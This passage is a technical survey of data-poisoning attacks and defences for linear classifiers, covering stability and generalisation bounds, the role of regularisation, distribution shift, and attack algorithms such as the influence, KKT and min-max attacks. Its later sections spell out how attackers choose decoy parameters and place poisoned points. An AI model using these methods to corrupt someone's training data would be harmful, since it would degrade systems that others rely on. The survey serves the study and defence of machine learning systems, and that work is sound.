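Uniform convergence bounds are loose partly because they ignore the training procedure, which algorithmic stability takes into account. Training is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's loss on any point. The gap between training and test loss, averaged over random training sets, can't exceed the largest such change. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, recall the classical result that, with a training penalty of fixed strength λ, the expected gap shrinks in proportion to L²/(λn), much faster than 1/√n. Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights.

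The classical argument compares two training sets that differ in one example. It fails when the attacker sees the whole clean sample, because replacing one clean example can lead the attacker to choose an entirely different set of εn poisoned points, changing up to 1 + εn training examples at once. For a convex loss with a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², replacing k of the N training examples changes the loss on any point by at most 2kL²/(λN).

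When L = 1, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, a training set with 10,000 clean examples has 300 poisoned ones. If the poisoned examples are fixed, replacing one clean example changes the loss by at most 0.002. If all the poisoned examples may change as well, the limit is 0.58. With a million clean examples, the first limit falls to 0.00002, but the second is still 0.58 because the number of poisoned examples grows in proportion to the number of clean ones.

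The bound's failure does not prove that the gap is large. Suppose an attacker prepares two attacks and chooses between them based on whether a certain image is among the clean examples. Swapping that image may change the trained model completely, so the procedure is unstable, but an attacker with only two options has little room to exploit chance features of the sample. A defender who uses a penalty also still has a guarantee, because the penalty implies a cap on the norm, so the uniform bound applies, at its slower rate.

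Recent work on stability under poisoning mostly studies a weaker attacker. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) considers a server that combines updates from n workers, f of which misbehave. The data poisoners know the honest workers' distributions and commit to a dataset before training starts. The paper measures stability by changing one honest example while keeping the poisoned data fixed. Even so, poisoning worsens stability by an amount of order f/(n − f), which is 0.11 when 10 of 100 workers are poisoned, up to a constant factor. Giving each honest worker more data does not reduce this amount.

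The same paper also treats Byzantine workers, who can send the server anything and react to what they observe. When at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, the damage to stability can be of order √(f/(n − 2f)) or more. In the proof, the attackers watch for a change in a single honest example and respond with an arbitrarily large update. Boudou and colleagues note that their data poisoners cannot do this because they have committed to a fixed dataset. In the game of Steinhardt and his co-authors, the attacker also commits to a fixed dataset, but only after reading every clean example, so the choice of dataset can depend on a single example in the same way. The feasible set still limits how the attacker can respond to that example. Neither of the two rates therefore carries over directly to this game.

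*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) includes the stronger attacker in its definition of stability. For each clean sample and test example, the attacker chooses the poisoned version of the sample, within its budget, that is most likely to change the prediction on that example. Prediction stability is the probability of a changed prediction, averaged over samples and test examples. The learner's error under poisoning is at least the larger of its prediction stability and its clean error, and at most their sum. If the clean error is 5% and the prediction stability is 8%, the poisoned error lies between 8% and 13%.

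This definition handles an attacker who has seen everything, including the test example. But it requires finding the worst poisoned version of each sample, which is the hard search that replacing test loss with training loss was supposed to avoid.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute stability for the dataset at hand instead of deriving it from general assumptions. They use Abstract Gradient Training, a method also used to certify models against poisoning, to bound the weights that training could reach if a given number of training examples were replaced. Since stability on one dataset is weak evidence of stability on others, they also allow several replacements and give less weight to datasets further from the observed one. If stability worsens at most linearly with the number of replacements, their bound on the expected gap between training and test loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where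 n is the number of training examples.

Their main theorem bounds the average gap between training and test loss over random samples, and they sketch a looser bound for a single realised sample. The single-sample gap matters more here because an attacker faces one defender with one sample. The theorem also assumes a training procedure with no attacker. Applying it to poisoning would require certifying the attacker and defender together, with up to 1 + εn examples changing at a time. A bound proportional to that number would again stop shrinking as n increases.

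### A test set that the attacker has seen

Measuring loss on a finite test set, as Koh and colleagues do in their experiments, introduces a second sampling error, which is the difference between the average loss on the test set and the expected loss on the distribution. This error is small if the attacker has not seen the test set. For a model with a true error of 5%, the measured error on Dogfish's 600 test images has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

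In these experiments, though, the attacker knows the test set and can also exploit its chance features. Koh and colleagues find decoy parameters by training models on the clean data plus copies of test examples with flipped labels. On Enron, they generate 99 candidates this way, discard those that another candidate beats on both test error and training loss, and build attacks from the remaining 48. They keep the attack that does the most damage on the same test set. The resulting test error may overstate the damage on new e-mails.

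A bound for this situation must again cover every model at once, with the size of the test set in place of n. It must also limit the gap in the other direction, so that the average loss on the test set is not far above the expected loss, and the two-sided version of the theorem is useful for this. For 95% confidence overall, each direction can have a failure probability of 0.025. On Dogfish, the allowance per unit of ρR is then 0.079 for the training set and 0.137 for the test set. The total, 0.216, is nearly three times the figure in the table. For IMDB, with 25,000 reviews in each set, the total is 0.042. Collecting more training data does not reduce the test set's share of the allowance.

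### Sharper bounds that still cover every model

Some refinements reduce the allowance and still protect against an attacker who has seen the sample. The simplest replaces R in the derivation above with the root-mean-square length of the clean examples. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) supports this with tight bounds on the complexity computed from a particular sample. The pixel format of MNIST-1-7 guarantees only that R is at most 28, but an image with 100 white pixels on a black background has length 10. If that length were typical, the first term would be almost three times smaller.

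Another option is to bound the test error directly rather than through the hinge loss. In a second corollary of Kakade and colleagues, the test error is at most the share of clean examples with a margin below γ, plus 4ρR/(γ√n), plus two smaller terms. The bound holds for every γ and every allowed θ at once. For MNIST-1-7 at ρR = 10, the added terms total 0.37 at γ = 1 and 0.09 at γ = 5, but at γ = 5 every clean example with a margin below 5 counts as a mistake. The margin matters only relative to the norm. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* explains that a bound without the norm would be meaningless, because multiplying θ by a constant can produce any margin.

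A third kind of bound improves when the training loss is low, which is the situation an overfitting attack creates. *Local Rademacher complexities* proves bounds of the following form for losses between 0 and 1, for every model in the class:

expected loss ≤ K/(K − 1) · training loss + 6K·r* + (11 + 5K)·x/n

Here K is any number above 1, x sets the confidence level, and r* measures the complexity of only the models with small loss. An upper limit on r* can be computed from the data. With K = 2, 95% confidence and n = 13,007, the last term is about 0.007, or about 0.07 when rescaled to the hinge loss at ρR = 10, which runs from 0 to 11. The training loss is doubled, which adds little to the bound if the loss is 0.01 and a great deal if it is 0.3.

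Whether the result beats the simpler bound depends on r*, which is small only if the models that fit the clean data behave similarly on new data. In the made-up dataset above, they do not. A model with norm 2 is within the cap and has zero clean training loss but a test loss of 0.35, so any valid bound of this form must allow a test loss of at least 0.35.

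## What regularisation does to the approximation and to the damage

The bounds in the previous section depend on a cap on the weights, and Koh and colleagues set a similar condition for step (i) by asking for an "appropriately regularized" model. Regularisation could help a defender by bringing the training loss and the test loss closer together, which would make the certificate more trustworthy, or by reducing the harm that poisoned points do. A strong enough penalty always brings the two losses together. Researchers dispute whether it also reduces the harm, and the experimental results are mixed.

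### The norm cap implied by a penalty

A defender who uses a penalty never chooses a cap ρ, but the penalty implies one. The defender minimises

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + average hinge loss on the training set.

At θ = 0 the penalty is zero and every example has a hinge loss of 1, so the objective equals 1. The trained model θ̂ minimises the objective, so its value there is at most 1. Since the hinge loss is never negative, the penalty alone is also at most 1:

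(λ/2)‖θ̂‖² ≤ 1, and therefore ‖θ̂‖ ≤ √(2/λ).

This argument holds for any training set, whether clean, poisoned or filtered, so no attacker can push the weights past this cap.

A slightly longer argument tightens the cap on ‖θ̂‖ by a factor of √2. If we multiply the trained weights θ̂ by a number c and raise c from 0 to 1, the average hinge loss goes from 1 to L̂, the training loss of θ̂. This loss is convex in c, so its downward slope at c = 1 is at most its average downward slope, 1 − L̂. The penalty's upward slope at c = 1 is λ‖θ̂‖². The two slopes cancel there because θ̂ minimises the objective, so λ‖θ̂‖² ≤ 1 − L̂ ≤ 1, which gives ‖θ̂‖ ≤ √(1/λ).

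Koh and colleagues chose λ for each dataset by validation. The last column of the table gives the largest length R that examples can have for the previous section's theorem, combined with the sharper cap, to guarantee a generalisation gap of at most 0.05.

| Dataset | λ | √(2/λ) | √(1/λ) | Greatest R for an allowance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.01 | 14.1 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Dogfish | 1.10 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
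| Enron | 0.09 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| IMDB | 0.01 | 14.1 | 10 | 0.25 |

Real examples are much longer than this. An e-mail or film review that contains only one word, once, has length 1, and an image with several white pixels is longer. The penalties in these experiments therefore cap the weights, but far too loosely for the theorem to guarantee step (i).

### What happens when λ is very large

As λ grows, the cap on ‖θ̂‖ shrinks towards zero, and so do the model's weights. A second limit on the norm is tighter when λ is large. Each training example's loss has a gradient of norm at most R, the length of the longest example (here including the poisoned ones), so the average gradient also has norm at most R. The penalty's gradient has norm λ‖θ̂‖. The two cancel at the minimum, so ‖θ̂‖ ≤ R/λ, and no example can get a score larger than R²/λ.

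With R = 10 and λ = 4,000, every score lies between −0.025 and 0.025, so the training loss and the test loss both lie between 0.975 and 1.025, whatever the attacker does. Step (i) is accurate to within 0.05, but the certificate is useless because a hinge loss of about 1 is compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%.

The classifier itself may still be good, since its predictions depend only on the signs of the scores. Once λ is at least R², no margin exceeds 1, every example pulls with its full force, and the trained model has a simple formula:

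θ̂ = (1/λ) · (average of yx over the training set)

Further increases in λ shorten this vector without changing its direction, so the predictions no longer change. The poisoned points remain in the average, and a larger λ does not reduce their share of it.

The made-up dataset from the previous section, with its one useful feature and 2,047 noisy ones, shows how much harm can remain. With λ above about 513, the clean model gets roughly 0.01% of new examples wrong. Now let the attacker add 54 points (ε = 0.03) with positive labels, each 23 units from the positive centroid in the direction of the negative one. This is as far as the sphere defence allows. The poisoned points reduce the average of yx along the first feature from 1 to 0.34 of its clean scale, while the random noise in the average stays as it was. The error rises to about 10%, and it would be the same at λ = 1,000 or λ = 1,000,000.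 (A slab defence would remove these particular points.)

### What "suitably regularised" has to mean

The regularisation penalty must therefore be strong enough to keep the generalisation gap small for every model an allowed attack can produce, but weak enough that the model fits the clean data well when there is no attack. If the fit is poor, the bound is too high to be useful.

More clean examples make the gap smaller at any given λ, which widens the range of suitable values to include weaker penalties. With few examples, the range may be empty. On Dogfish, for instance, a cap tight enough for the theorem also rules out a low training loss. A weaker penalty may still keep the real gap small there, but a defender would need evidence from the data to know that.

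Choosing λ by validation on clean data is not designed to meet this condition. It selects the λ that gives the lowest error without an attack, and it compares only models trained on clean data. Koh and colleagues also point out that a real defender has no clean data to validate on and would have to choose λ using the combined set.

### How a penalty can reduce the damage, and how it can add to it

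A penalty works well against overfitting attacks. In the made-up dataset, the direction v is orthogonal to every clean example. Suppose the attacker places 54 poisoned points at the positive centroid, shifts them along v, and labels them negative. A model that doesn't fit them has a loss of about 2 on each. They make up 2.9% of the training set, so fitting them perfectly lowers the average loss by about 0.058. A weight of size b along v adds λb²/2 to the penalty, so the defender's trained model will have such a weight only if it lowers the average loss by at least that much. This means b is at most √(0.117/λ).

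With λ = 0.01, the weight along v can be at most 3.4. A weight that large would shift the scores of new examples by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1.7. A correct score has a margin of about 1, so many predictions could change. With λ = 0.09 the standard deviation can be at most 0.57, and with λ = 1.10 at most 0.16, which is nearly harmless.

The opposite can happen when the poisoned points compete with the clean ones for the same weight. Take the one-weight classifier from the first section, with the poisoned point at t = 5. Without a penalty this attack fails and training settles at θ = 1. With a penalty, the defender minimises

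(λ/2)θ² + [10 · max(0, 1 − θ) + max(0, 1 + 5θ)] / 11.

Between 0 and 1, the loss falls at a rate of 5/11 as θ increases, and the penalty rises at a rate of λθ. The minimum is therefore at 5/(11λ) or 1, whichever is smaller. At λ = 0.09 the model still reaches θ = 1 and has a test loss of zero. At λ = 0.9 it stops at θ = 0.51, and the test loss is 0.49. Without the poisoned point, θ would reach 1 even at λ = 0.9. Neither the penalty nor the poisoned point raises the test loss on its own, but together they raise the loss on every clean example.

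All the predictions are still correct in this small case. In a real dataset, some clean examples already have a small margin, so weaker weights on the useful features can cause errors. This damage appears in the clean training loss as well as the test loss, so the certificate accounts for it, unlike overfitting damage, which appears only in the test loss. A stronger penalty can therefore make the certificate more reliable while increasing the damage it has to bound.

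### The Enron experiment

Koh and colleagues measured the net effect on the Enron spam data. They built their attacks for a defender with λ = 0.09, then trained defenders with λ from 0.009 to 0.9 on the same poisoned data (ε = 0.03). Over this range, the cap √(1/λ) falls from 10.5 to 1.05.

Under the sphere defence, test error generally rose with λ. The filter could not have caused this, because the sphere defence uses only the points' positions and so removes the same points at every λ. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack, which follows the gradient of the test loss, produced an error below 10%, compared with 18.3% in the main experiment. The min-max attack with decoy parameters still reached 22%.

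Results were more mixed for a filter that removes points with a high loss. A stronger penalty changes the fitted model, and some poisoned points that had passed the filter at λ = 0.09 then stood out by their high loss. For the min-max attack, however, the error at first rose as λ increased above 0.09. Koh and colleagues suspect that this attack had a wider margin for evading the filter, because it accepts only points with a loss of at most 0.25 under the decoy parameters.

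They conclude that their attacks do not exploit overfitting, since a stronger penalty did not weaken them. In their explanation, a heavily penalised model has trouble fitting the poisoned and clean points together, so it fits the clean points worse and makes more mistakes on new data. The one-weight example works in much the same way.

The result at λ = 0.009 is good evidence for this view, since a weak penalty allows the most overfitting and the error did not rise there. But the experiment does not rule out overfitting, because the test error combines two kinds of damage that respond to λ in opposite ways. Suppose an attack raises the clean training loss by 0.20 and the generalisation gap by 0.10 at λ = 0.09, and by 0.40 and 0.02 at λ = 0.9. The total damage rises from 0.30 to 0.42, even though overfitting caused a third of the damage at λ = 0.09.

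Some of the rise may also come from the stronger penalty itself, because the experiment measures the poisoned model's error, which includes any mistakes the penalty would cause without any poison. The experiment also kept the attacker's points the same throughout. An attacker who knew the defender would use λ = 0.009 could have designed an attack for that model, perhaps one that did exploit overfitting.

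The decoy parameters are a further reason for caution, because they combine high test error with low training loss, which is close to a definition of overfitting. Enron has 5,116 features and 4,137 clean examples, so there are at least 979 independent directions in which a model's parameters can move without changing its predictions on those examples. The penalty limits this movement, but at λ = 0.09 it caps the parameter norm at 3.3, which still leaves some room.

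A more direct test than varying λ would be to compare one poisoned model's loss on the clean training e-mails with its loss on e-mails that neither the attacker nor the defender has seen. If the two losses are close, the damage shows up in training loss, and step (i) holds for that attack.

### Choosing λ again after the attack

Javier Carnerero-Cano, Luis Muñoz-González and their co-authors view regularisation more favourably in three papers. They object to studies that keep λ fixed however much poison the attacker adds, mainly a 2015 study by Xiao and colleagues that found regularised linear classifiers very vulnerable. A defender who tunes λ would probably choose a different value once the data are poisoned, so an analysis with a fixed λ may overstate the attacker's power.

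In their setup the defender has a small validation set that the attacker cannot alter, though the attacker can see it. The defender trains the weights on the poisoned data and picks the λ that gives the lowest loss on the validation set. The attacker tries to make that same validation loss as high as possible. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, write the problem as

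min over λ of max over P of the validation loss of θ̂,

where θ̂ minimises the penalised training loss on C ∪ P.

The algorithm searches for a solution by gradient steps. It starts with copies of clean examples with their labels flipped. It trains the model for a set number of steps, then works backwards through those steps to estimate how the validation loss would change with each poisoned feature and with λ. It then moves the poisoned features in the direction that raises the validation loss and λ in the direction that lowers it, and trains again.

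A small synthetic example has 16 training points in each of two classes, 64 validation points and a single poisoned point. The poisoned point can move the decision boundary a long way if there is no penalty, but barely moves it if the penalty is strong. The penalty strength λ that works best on the validation set depends on where the poisoned point is, and is largest where that point would do most harm to an unpenalised model.

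Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, ran the attack on three image problems: handwritten zeros and eights, T-shirts and pullovers, and the dogs and fish that also make up Dogfish. Each had 512 training examples, 171 validation examples and up to 85 poisoned points. With logistic regression, they compared four ways of setting the penalty:

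| Penalty | Without an attack | As the poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Tuned on clean data | Low error | Error rises sharply |
| Very strong | High error, because the model underfits | Error rises only slightly |
| Re-tuned on trusted data | As low as with clean tuning | Error rises moderately, then levels off |

The re-tuned λ grew with the number of poisoned points. The 2020 paper also tested a neural network on the dog and fish images. With a very weak penalty, its error rose to 12% when poisoned points made up 16.6% of the training set. With re-tuning, the error stopped rising once the poisoned fraction reached about 10%.

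Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of the three studies, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They used 5,000 training examples per problem, added a dataset of aeroplane and frog photographs, and also tried a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The pattern was the same throughout, and the benefit was greater for neural networks than for logistic regression. The poisoned points replaced up to 1,750 clean examples, leaving 3,250, so the poisoned fraction as defined here reaches ε = 0.54. This means the attacker can also delete clean data, which the game of Steinhardt and colleagues does not allow.

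A larger validation set did not always help the defender. With re-tuning, a smaller validation set gave lower error on handwritten digits and clothing but higher error on the photographs. The attacker targets the same validation examples, so an attack can overfit to a small set and then carry over less well to new data.

These results depend on how strong the attacks were. The search is local, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say it may find suboptimal solutions. A moderate error under re-tuning could therefore mean that the defender is safe or that the search missed a stronger attack. Gradient attacks can miss much stronger attacks. On MNIST-1-7 with ε = 0.3, the influence attack of Koh and colleagues raised the error by 7.5 percentage points, while a more specialised method raised it by 39.

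### Why the two groups disagree

Re-tuning explains only part of the disagreement. Koh and colleagues varied λ to test what happens if the attacker guesses it wrong, and their defender never chose λ in response to the poison. But Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also found that a strong fixed penalty protected the model. The two sets of results conflict directly on that point, and other differences between the experiments must account for that.

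| | Koh and colleagues | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2020 | Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Enron e-mails | Images | Images |
| Training examples | 4,137 | 512 | 5,000 |
| Most poison | 3% | 16.6% | 35% |
| Filtering | Yes | None | None |
| Attack when λ changes | Stays the same | Built anew | Built anew |
| Trusted validation data | None for the defender under attack | 171 examples | 500 or 1,000 examples |

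The most important difference between the two studies may be that Koh and colleagues kept the poisoned points fixed, while Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built a new attack for each setting and found weak penalties the most dangerous. An attack built for λ = 0.09 may well be less effective against a defender who uses λ = 0.009, which makes the weak penalty look safer than it is. Of the attacks Koh and colleagues tested, the influence attack is the most similar to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attack, and it was the one that lost most of its effect at λ = 0.009. The min-max attack caused nearly as much error at λ = 0.009 as the 23.7% it caused at λ = 0.09. The Enron results therefore give defenders little reason to expect a weaker penalty to protect them, although Koh and colleagues suggest that defenders might want to use one.

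Filtering could matter too. In the image experiments, the attacker may place a point anywhere in the permitted range of pixel values, however far it is from the rest of its class. Such a point can change an unpenalised model a lot, and a penalty reduces the change. On Enron, the sphere and slab defences have already excluded the most extreme points. The attacks that get through consist of many similar points close to the clean data, which are hard for a penalised model to fit alongside the clean examples. As λ increased, the sphere defence removed the same points and the high-loss filter often removed more, so the 2023 paper is not quite right to summarise the Enron result as showing that a larger λ can make outlier detectors less effective.

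The type of data and the amount of poison also differ, and no experiment in these papers varies one factor while holding the rest constant. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that the different threat models rule out a direct comparison. To settle the matter, someone would have to run the Enron experiment with its filters in place, build a new attack for every λ, and measure the clean model's error at each setting.

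Having trusted data probably matters most for a defender. In the image experiments, a λ tuned on clean data before the attack gave little protection, and the benefit came from choosing λ again using examples the attacker could not alter. Ordinary cross-validation on the combined data would put poisoned points in the validation sets too, and the papers contain no evidence that re-tuning works in that case.

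Re-tuning also complicates the approximate certificate, which assumes that the attacker cannot influence the penalty. A defender with a short list of candidate values could compute the bound for each and keep the highest, which would cover whichever λ they ended up using. That bound may be loose, because it includes values that the defender would never choose under that attack. A tighter analysis would have to model how the defender chooses λ. The attacker and the defender's training would then no longer share an objective, because the attacker maximises the validation loss while training minimises the penalised loss on the poisoned data. This is the kind of two-level problem that the switch to training loss was meant to avoid.

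## Test data from a different distribution

A large training set and a suitable penalty bring the clean training loss close to the expected loss on the distribution that produced the clean data. The training loss may still be far from the test loss if the model is used on data from a different distribution, as when a spam filter trained on one company's e-mail is used in a hospital.

Let D be the distribution of the clean training data and Q the distribution the model will face. If L_D(θ) and L_Q(θ) are the expected losses under each, the shift term is L_Q(θ) − L_D(θ). As the number of clean examples grows, the clean training loss converges to L_D(θ), but the shift term does not change. *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) gives a simple example in which the training data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model has a loss of 1 everywhere,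 and the other has zero loss on numbers below 1 and a huge loss on numbers from 1 upwards. Training picks the second model however many examples there are, and that model fails as soon as the data drift slightly upwards.

A very strong penalty shrinks the shift term by pushing every hinge loss towards 1, which makes the certificate useless. How much a moderate penalty helps depends on how far apart D and Q are.

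### A group that is rare in training and common in use

Suppose a group makes up 2% of D and 50% of Q. If the loss under D is 0.10 and all of it falls on the group, the group's average loss is 0.10/0.02 = 5.0, and the loss under Q is 2.5. If the same loss under D were spread evenly over all examples, the loss under Q would be only 0.10. A norm cap limits how large this gap can get. A loss of 5.0 requires a score of magnitude 4, but with ρR = 1 no example's loss can exceed 2, which limits the loss under Q to about 1.03.

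An attacker can concentrate the loss on a small group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clean training examples come from the group, and a model trained without a regularization penalty can give the group one score and everyone else another. Without an attack, the model fits every example perfectly. Now suppose the attacker adds 30 copies of clean examples with flipped labels, and the filter doesn't remove them. If all 30 are copies of group members, they outnumber the 20 real ones, and the model predicts the wrong label for the group. Adding 30 flipped copies of examples from outside the group would not change any predicted label, because the 980 correctly labeled examples outnumber them.

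| | Copies of ordinary examples | Copies of group members |
|---|---|---|
| Average poisoned loss | 2.0 | 0 |
| Clean training loss | 0 | 0.04 |
| Combined training loss | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Loss under Q | 0 | 1.0 |

A min-max attacker would choose the harmless attack of the two. A certificate of 0.06 would be correct for D but far too low for Q, where the second attack makes half the predictions wrong.

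The shift term here is zero before the attack and 0.96 after it. A defender who tests a clean model on both distributions and finds no difference therefore learns little about what happens under poisoning. A useful bound has to hold for every model the attacker could produce.

### Bounding the shift by a density ratio

Domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another, offers several bounds of this kind. The simplest uses the density ratio w(x, y), which is how many times more likely an example is under Q than under D. In the group example, w is 0.50/0.02 = 25 for the group and 0.50/0.98, or about 0.51, for everyone else. The loss under Q equals the average of w times the loss under D. Since the hinge loss is never negative, a ceiling B on the ratio gives

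L_Q(θ) ≤ B · L_D(θ), so the shift term is at most (B − 1) · L_D(θ).

With B = 25 and a loss of 0.04 under D, the bound on the loss under Q is 25 × 0.04 = 1.0, which is exactly the loss the second attack achieves. If Q contains anything that never occurs under D, the ratio is infinite, so no finite B exists and the bound doesn't limit the loss.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) study importance weighting, which means training with each example weighted by its density ratio w. Instead of a ceiling on w, they use the weaker condition that the average of w² under D is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the loss under Q is then at most the square root of that average times the square root of the average squared loss under D. In the example, the average of w² is about 12.8 and the average squared loss is 0.08, which gives a bound of 1.01.

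A bound that ignores the model's loss under D is much looser. In lecture slides, Mohri shows that, for a loss never above b, the shift term is at most b times the total absolute difference between the two distributions, and asks whether such a bound is informative. The total difference in the example is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. At ρR = 10, the bound is 10.6, barely below the maximum possible loss of 11.

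*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduces the discrepancy distance. For each pair of allowed models, it compares how much they disagree on average under D and under Q, then takes the largest difference over all pairs. It therefore ignores differences between D and Q that don't affect the average disagreement of any such pair. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), it can give tighter results than an earlier distance due to Ben-David and colleagues. It can be estimated from unlabeled samples, but because it doesn't use labels, it cannot detect a change in them, and a bound based on it needs another term to account for that change.

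### Bounding the shift by how far the data move

The density ratio may be infinite even when the test data are only slightly altered versions of the training data. The Wasserstein distance is better suited to this case. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn D into Q.

If an example moves by a distance t and keeps its label, its score changes by at most ρt and so does its hinge loss. Averaging over the cheapest way of moving D to Q gives

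shift term ≤ ρ · W(D, Q),

where W counts only movements that keep the label. If labels change too, Lee and Raginsky's calculation adds up to twice the largest score, or 2ρR, for each example that changes its label. At ρR = 10, a change of label in 1% of cases can therefore add 0.2.

The bound is linear in ρ, so a tighter cap reduces the harm, but it can also raise the loss on clean data. Suppose a new scanner adds 0.01 to each of an image's 784 pixels, which moves the image by 0.01 · √784 = 0.28. For MNIST-1-7, the penalty implies a cap of 10, so the shift term could be as large as 2.8. A cap of 0.1 would reduce it to 0.028, but an image of length 10 could then score at most 1, and most examples would have a positive loss even without an attack. The bound is also pessimistic because it covers the worst case, in which the shift points in the direction to which the model is most sensitive.

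The published versions differ mainly in their conditions. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) requires the models to lie in the unit ball of a kernel space, whereas *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) requires only a limit on how fast a model's output changes with its input. The 2017 bound compares features without labels, so it adds a term for the lowest combined error that any single model achieves on the two distributions. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) connects these bounds to the cruder one in Mohri's slides. If the distance between any two different examples is set to one, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance, which is half the total absolute difference between the distributions.

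### Restating the certificate

A certificate can still bound the test loss after a shift if the defender knows a limit on the shift's size. If the density ratio of Q to the original distribution is at most B, the bound on the loss under Q is B times the original bound. A bound of 0.09 becomes 0.18 at B = 2 and 2.25 at B = 25. Errors in the original approximation grow by the same factor, so a generalisation gap of 0.03 can add as much as 0.75 at B = 25.

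A defender who knows the ratio itself, and not just its ceiling, can do something better and train with each example weighted by w. The weighted clean training loss then estimates the loss under Q directly, and the attacker and defender again share an objective. For a fixed model, the bound becomes

U_w(θ) = R_w(θ) + ε · (highest value of w(x, y) · ℓ(θ; x, y) over F),

where R_w is the weighted clean training loss. The catch is that the defender cannot tell poisoned points from clean ones and has to weight them by the same rule. A poisoned point placed in the group counts 25 times, so 3% poison can have the influence of 75%. Weighting also wastes data. Dividing n by the average of w² gives a common measure of the effective sample size, and by that measure the 13,007 images of MNIST-1-7 would be worth about 1,020. Cortes and her co-authors describe simple cases in which importance weighting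 fails even without an attacker.

If the shift is at most r in Wasserstein distance and leaves labels unchanged, the defender can either add ρr to the certificate or train with the extra penalty r‖θ‖. The loss under Q is at most L_D(θ) + r‖θ‖, so minimising J(θ, P) + r‖θ‖ minimises an approximate upper bound on the loss under every such Q. Algorithm 1's argument still holds with U(θ) + r‖θ‖ in place of U(θ). Lee and Raginsky study learners of this kind, which minimise the worst loss over all distributions within a given distance. They show that this worst loss exceeds the loss under any single distribution in that range by at most twice the distance times the rate at which the loss can change, here 2ρr.

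If the defender knows only that Q is some group within D, the guarantee for Q depends on the group's size. A group that makes up a share p of D has a density ratio of 1/p, so its loss is at most the certified loss divided by p. With a certified loss of 0.10, the bound on the group's error rate is below 50% only for groups larger than a fifth of the data. For groups smaller than a tenth, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

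### One test example

In the extreme case, the attacker targets a single example, and Q puts all its weight on that point. If the point is among MNIST-1-7's 13,007 training images, a loss of 10 on it adds 0.0008 to the clean training loss. Otherwise it adds nothing, and the objective that the min-max attack maximises leaves out the attacker's goal entirely.

Koh and colleagues restrict min-max to indiscriminate attacks for this reason, and the same restriction applies to the certificate. Steinhardt and colleagues certify a low average loss for Dogfish, and they note that an earlier attack by Koh and Liang on the same data aimed at specific test images. Such an attack can succeed without contradicting the certificate, which covers only average loss. It may also need relatively few poisoned points. Koh and colleagues cite work in which about 50 could be enough to cause an error on one test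 example, because the rest of the model can stay much as it was.

Certificates for individual predictions, such as those of Levine and Feizi, avoid this problem because they do not average over a distribution. But they cover only models trained with the procedure they were designed for, and do not show how an ordinary SVM behaves.

### Attacks that do without the proxy

An attacker with a target in mind can return to the two-level problem and look for a good solution without proving it optimal. The influence attack climbs the test loss directly. It starts with clean examples whose labels it flips, trains the model, and estimates how a small movement of a poisoned point x̃ would change the test loss:

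gradient = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃

Here g is the average gradient of the loss on the test examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The rightmost factor gives the change in the point's loss gradient as the point moves, H⁻¹ converts that into a change in the trained weights, and g converts the change in the weights into a change in test loss. The attack moves the point in the direction that increases test loss, returns it to the nearest position in the feasible set, and retrains. The test data enter only through g, so an attacker targeting one test example uses that example's gradient as g.

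The method needs test examples that represent the goal. It also needs a smooth loss. The hinge loss is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, and Koh and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version. The main drawback is computing time. For Enron, the Hessian H has about 26 million entries, and although the attack never writes them all out, it must solve a new system of equations at every step. The attack took 286 minutes to raise Enron's test error to 17%, and it was too slow to run on IMDB. It can also get stuck at a local maximum.

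The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, has two steps. The attacker first chooses the parameters they want the defender to learn, called the decoy parameters, and then looks for poisoned points that produce them. With a convex loss, the second step reduces to solving an equation, because parameters minimise the training objective exactly when the gradients of all its terms sum to zero there.

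Take, for example, the one-weight classifier with ten clean examples, one poisoned point at t and a penalty of λ = 0.9. The training gradient is zero when 9.9θ − 10 + t = 0, provided that the poisoned point still has a positive loss. An attacker who wants θ = −0.05, which gets every prediction wrong, solves for t and places the point at 10.495. For θ = −0.1 the equation gives t = 10.99, but at that weight the poisoned point would have zero loss and contribute no gradient. No single point can therefore produce this model, although two points at 5.54 can.

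For an SVM with a convex feasible set, Koh and colleagues prove that an attack can place all its poisoned points at two distinct locations, one per class, and still reach any parameters that an attack of the same size can reach. Their attack therefore searches only for the two locations and the split of poisoned points between them. For each split, the search is a convex problem. On Enron, the whole process reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while the min-max attack took 28 minutes. With more than two classes, the number of splits grows so fast that the search becomes impractical. The attack also depends on a good choice of decoy parameters, and the heuristic for finding them ignores the defender's filters.

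Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, also begin with a target model, but they add poisoned points one at a time. At each step the attacker trains on the data so far, finds the point whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target, and adds it. The largest such difference over all possible points measures how far the current model still is from the target. After T points, it is at most

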